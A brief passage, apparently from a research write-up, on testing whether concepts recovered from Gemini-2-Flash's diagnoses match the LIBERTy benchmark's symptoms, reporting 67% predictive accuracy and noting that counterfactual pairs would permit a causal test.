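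The concepts they recovered matched LIBERTy's symptoms. To check the causal links, they tested how well the concepts linked directly to the diagnosis predicted it. For Gemini-2-Flash, these concepts predicted the model's diagnosis with 67% accuracy, compared with an average of 61% for other sets of concepts. A confounded link could also pass this test, because it only measures prediction. LIBERTy's counterfactual pairs would allow a causal test of whether changing a symptom that the graph links to the diagnosis changes the model's answer.
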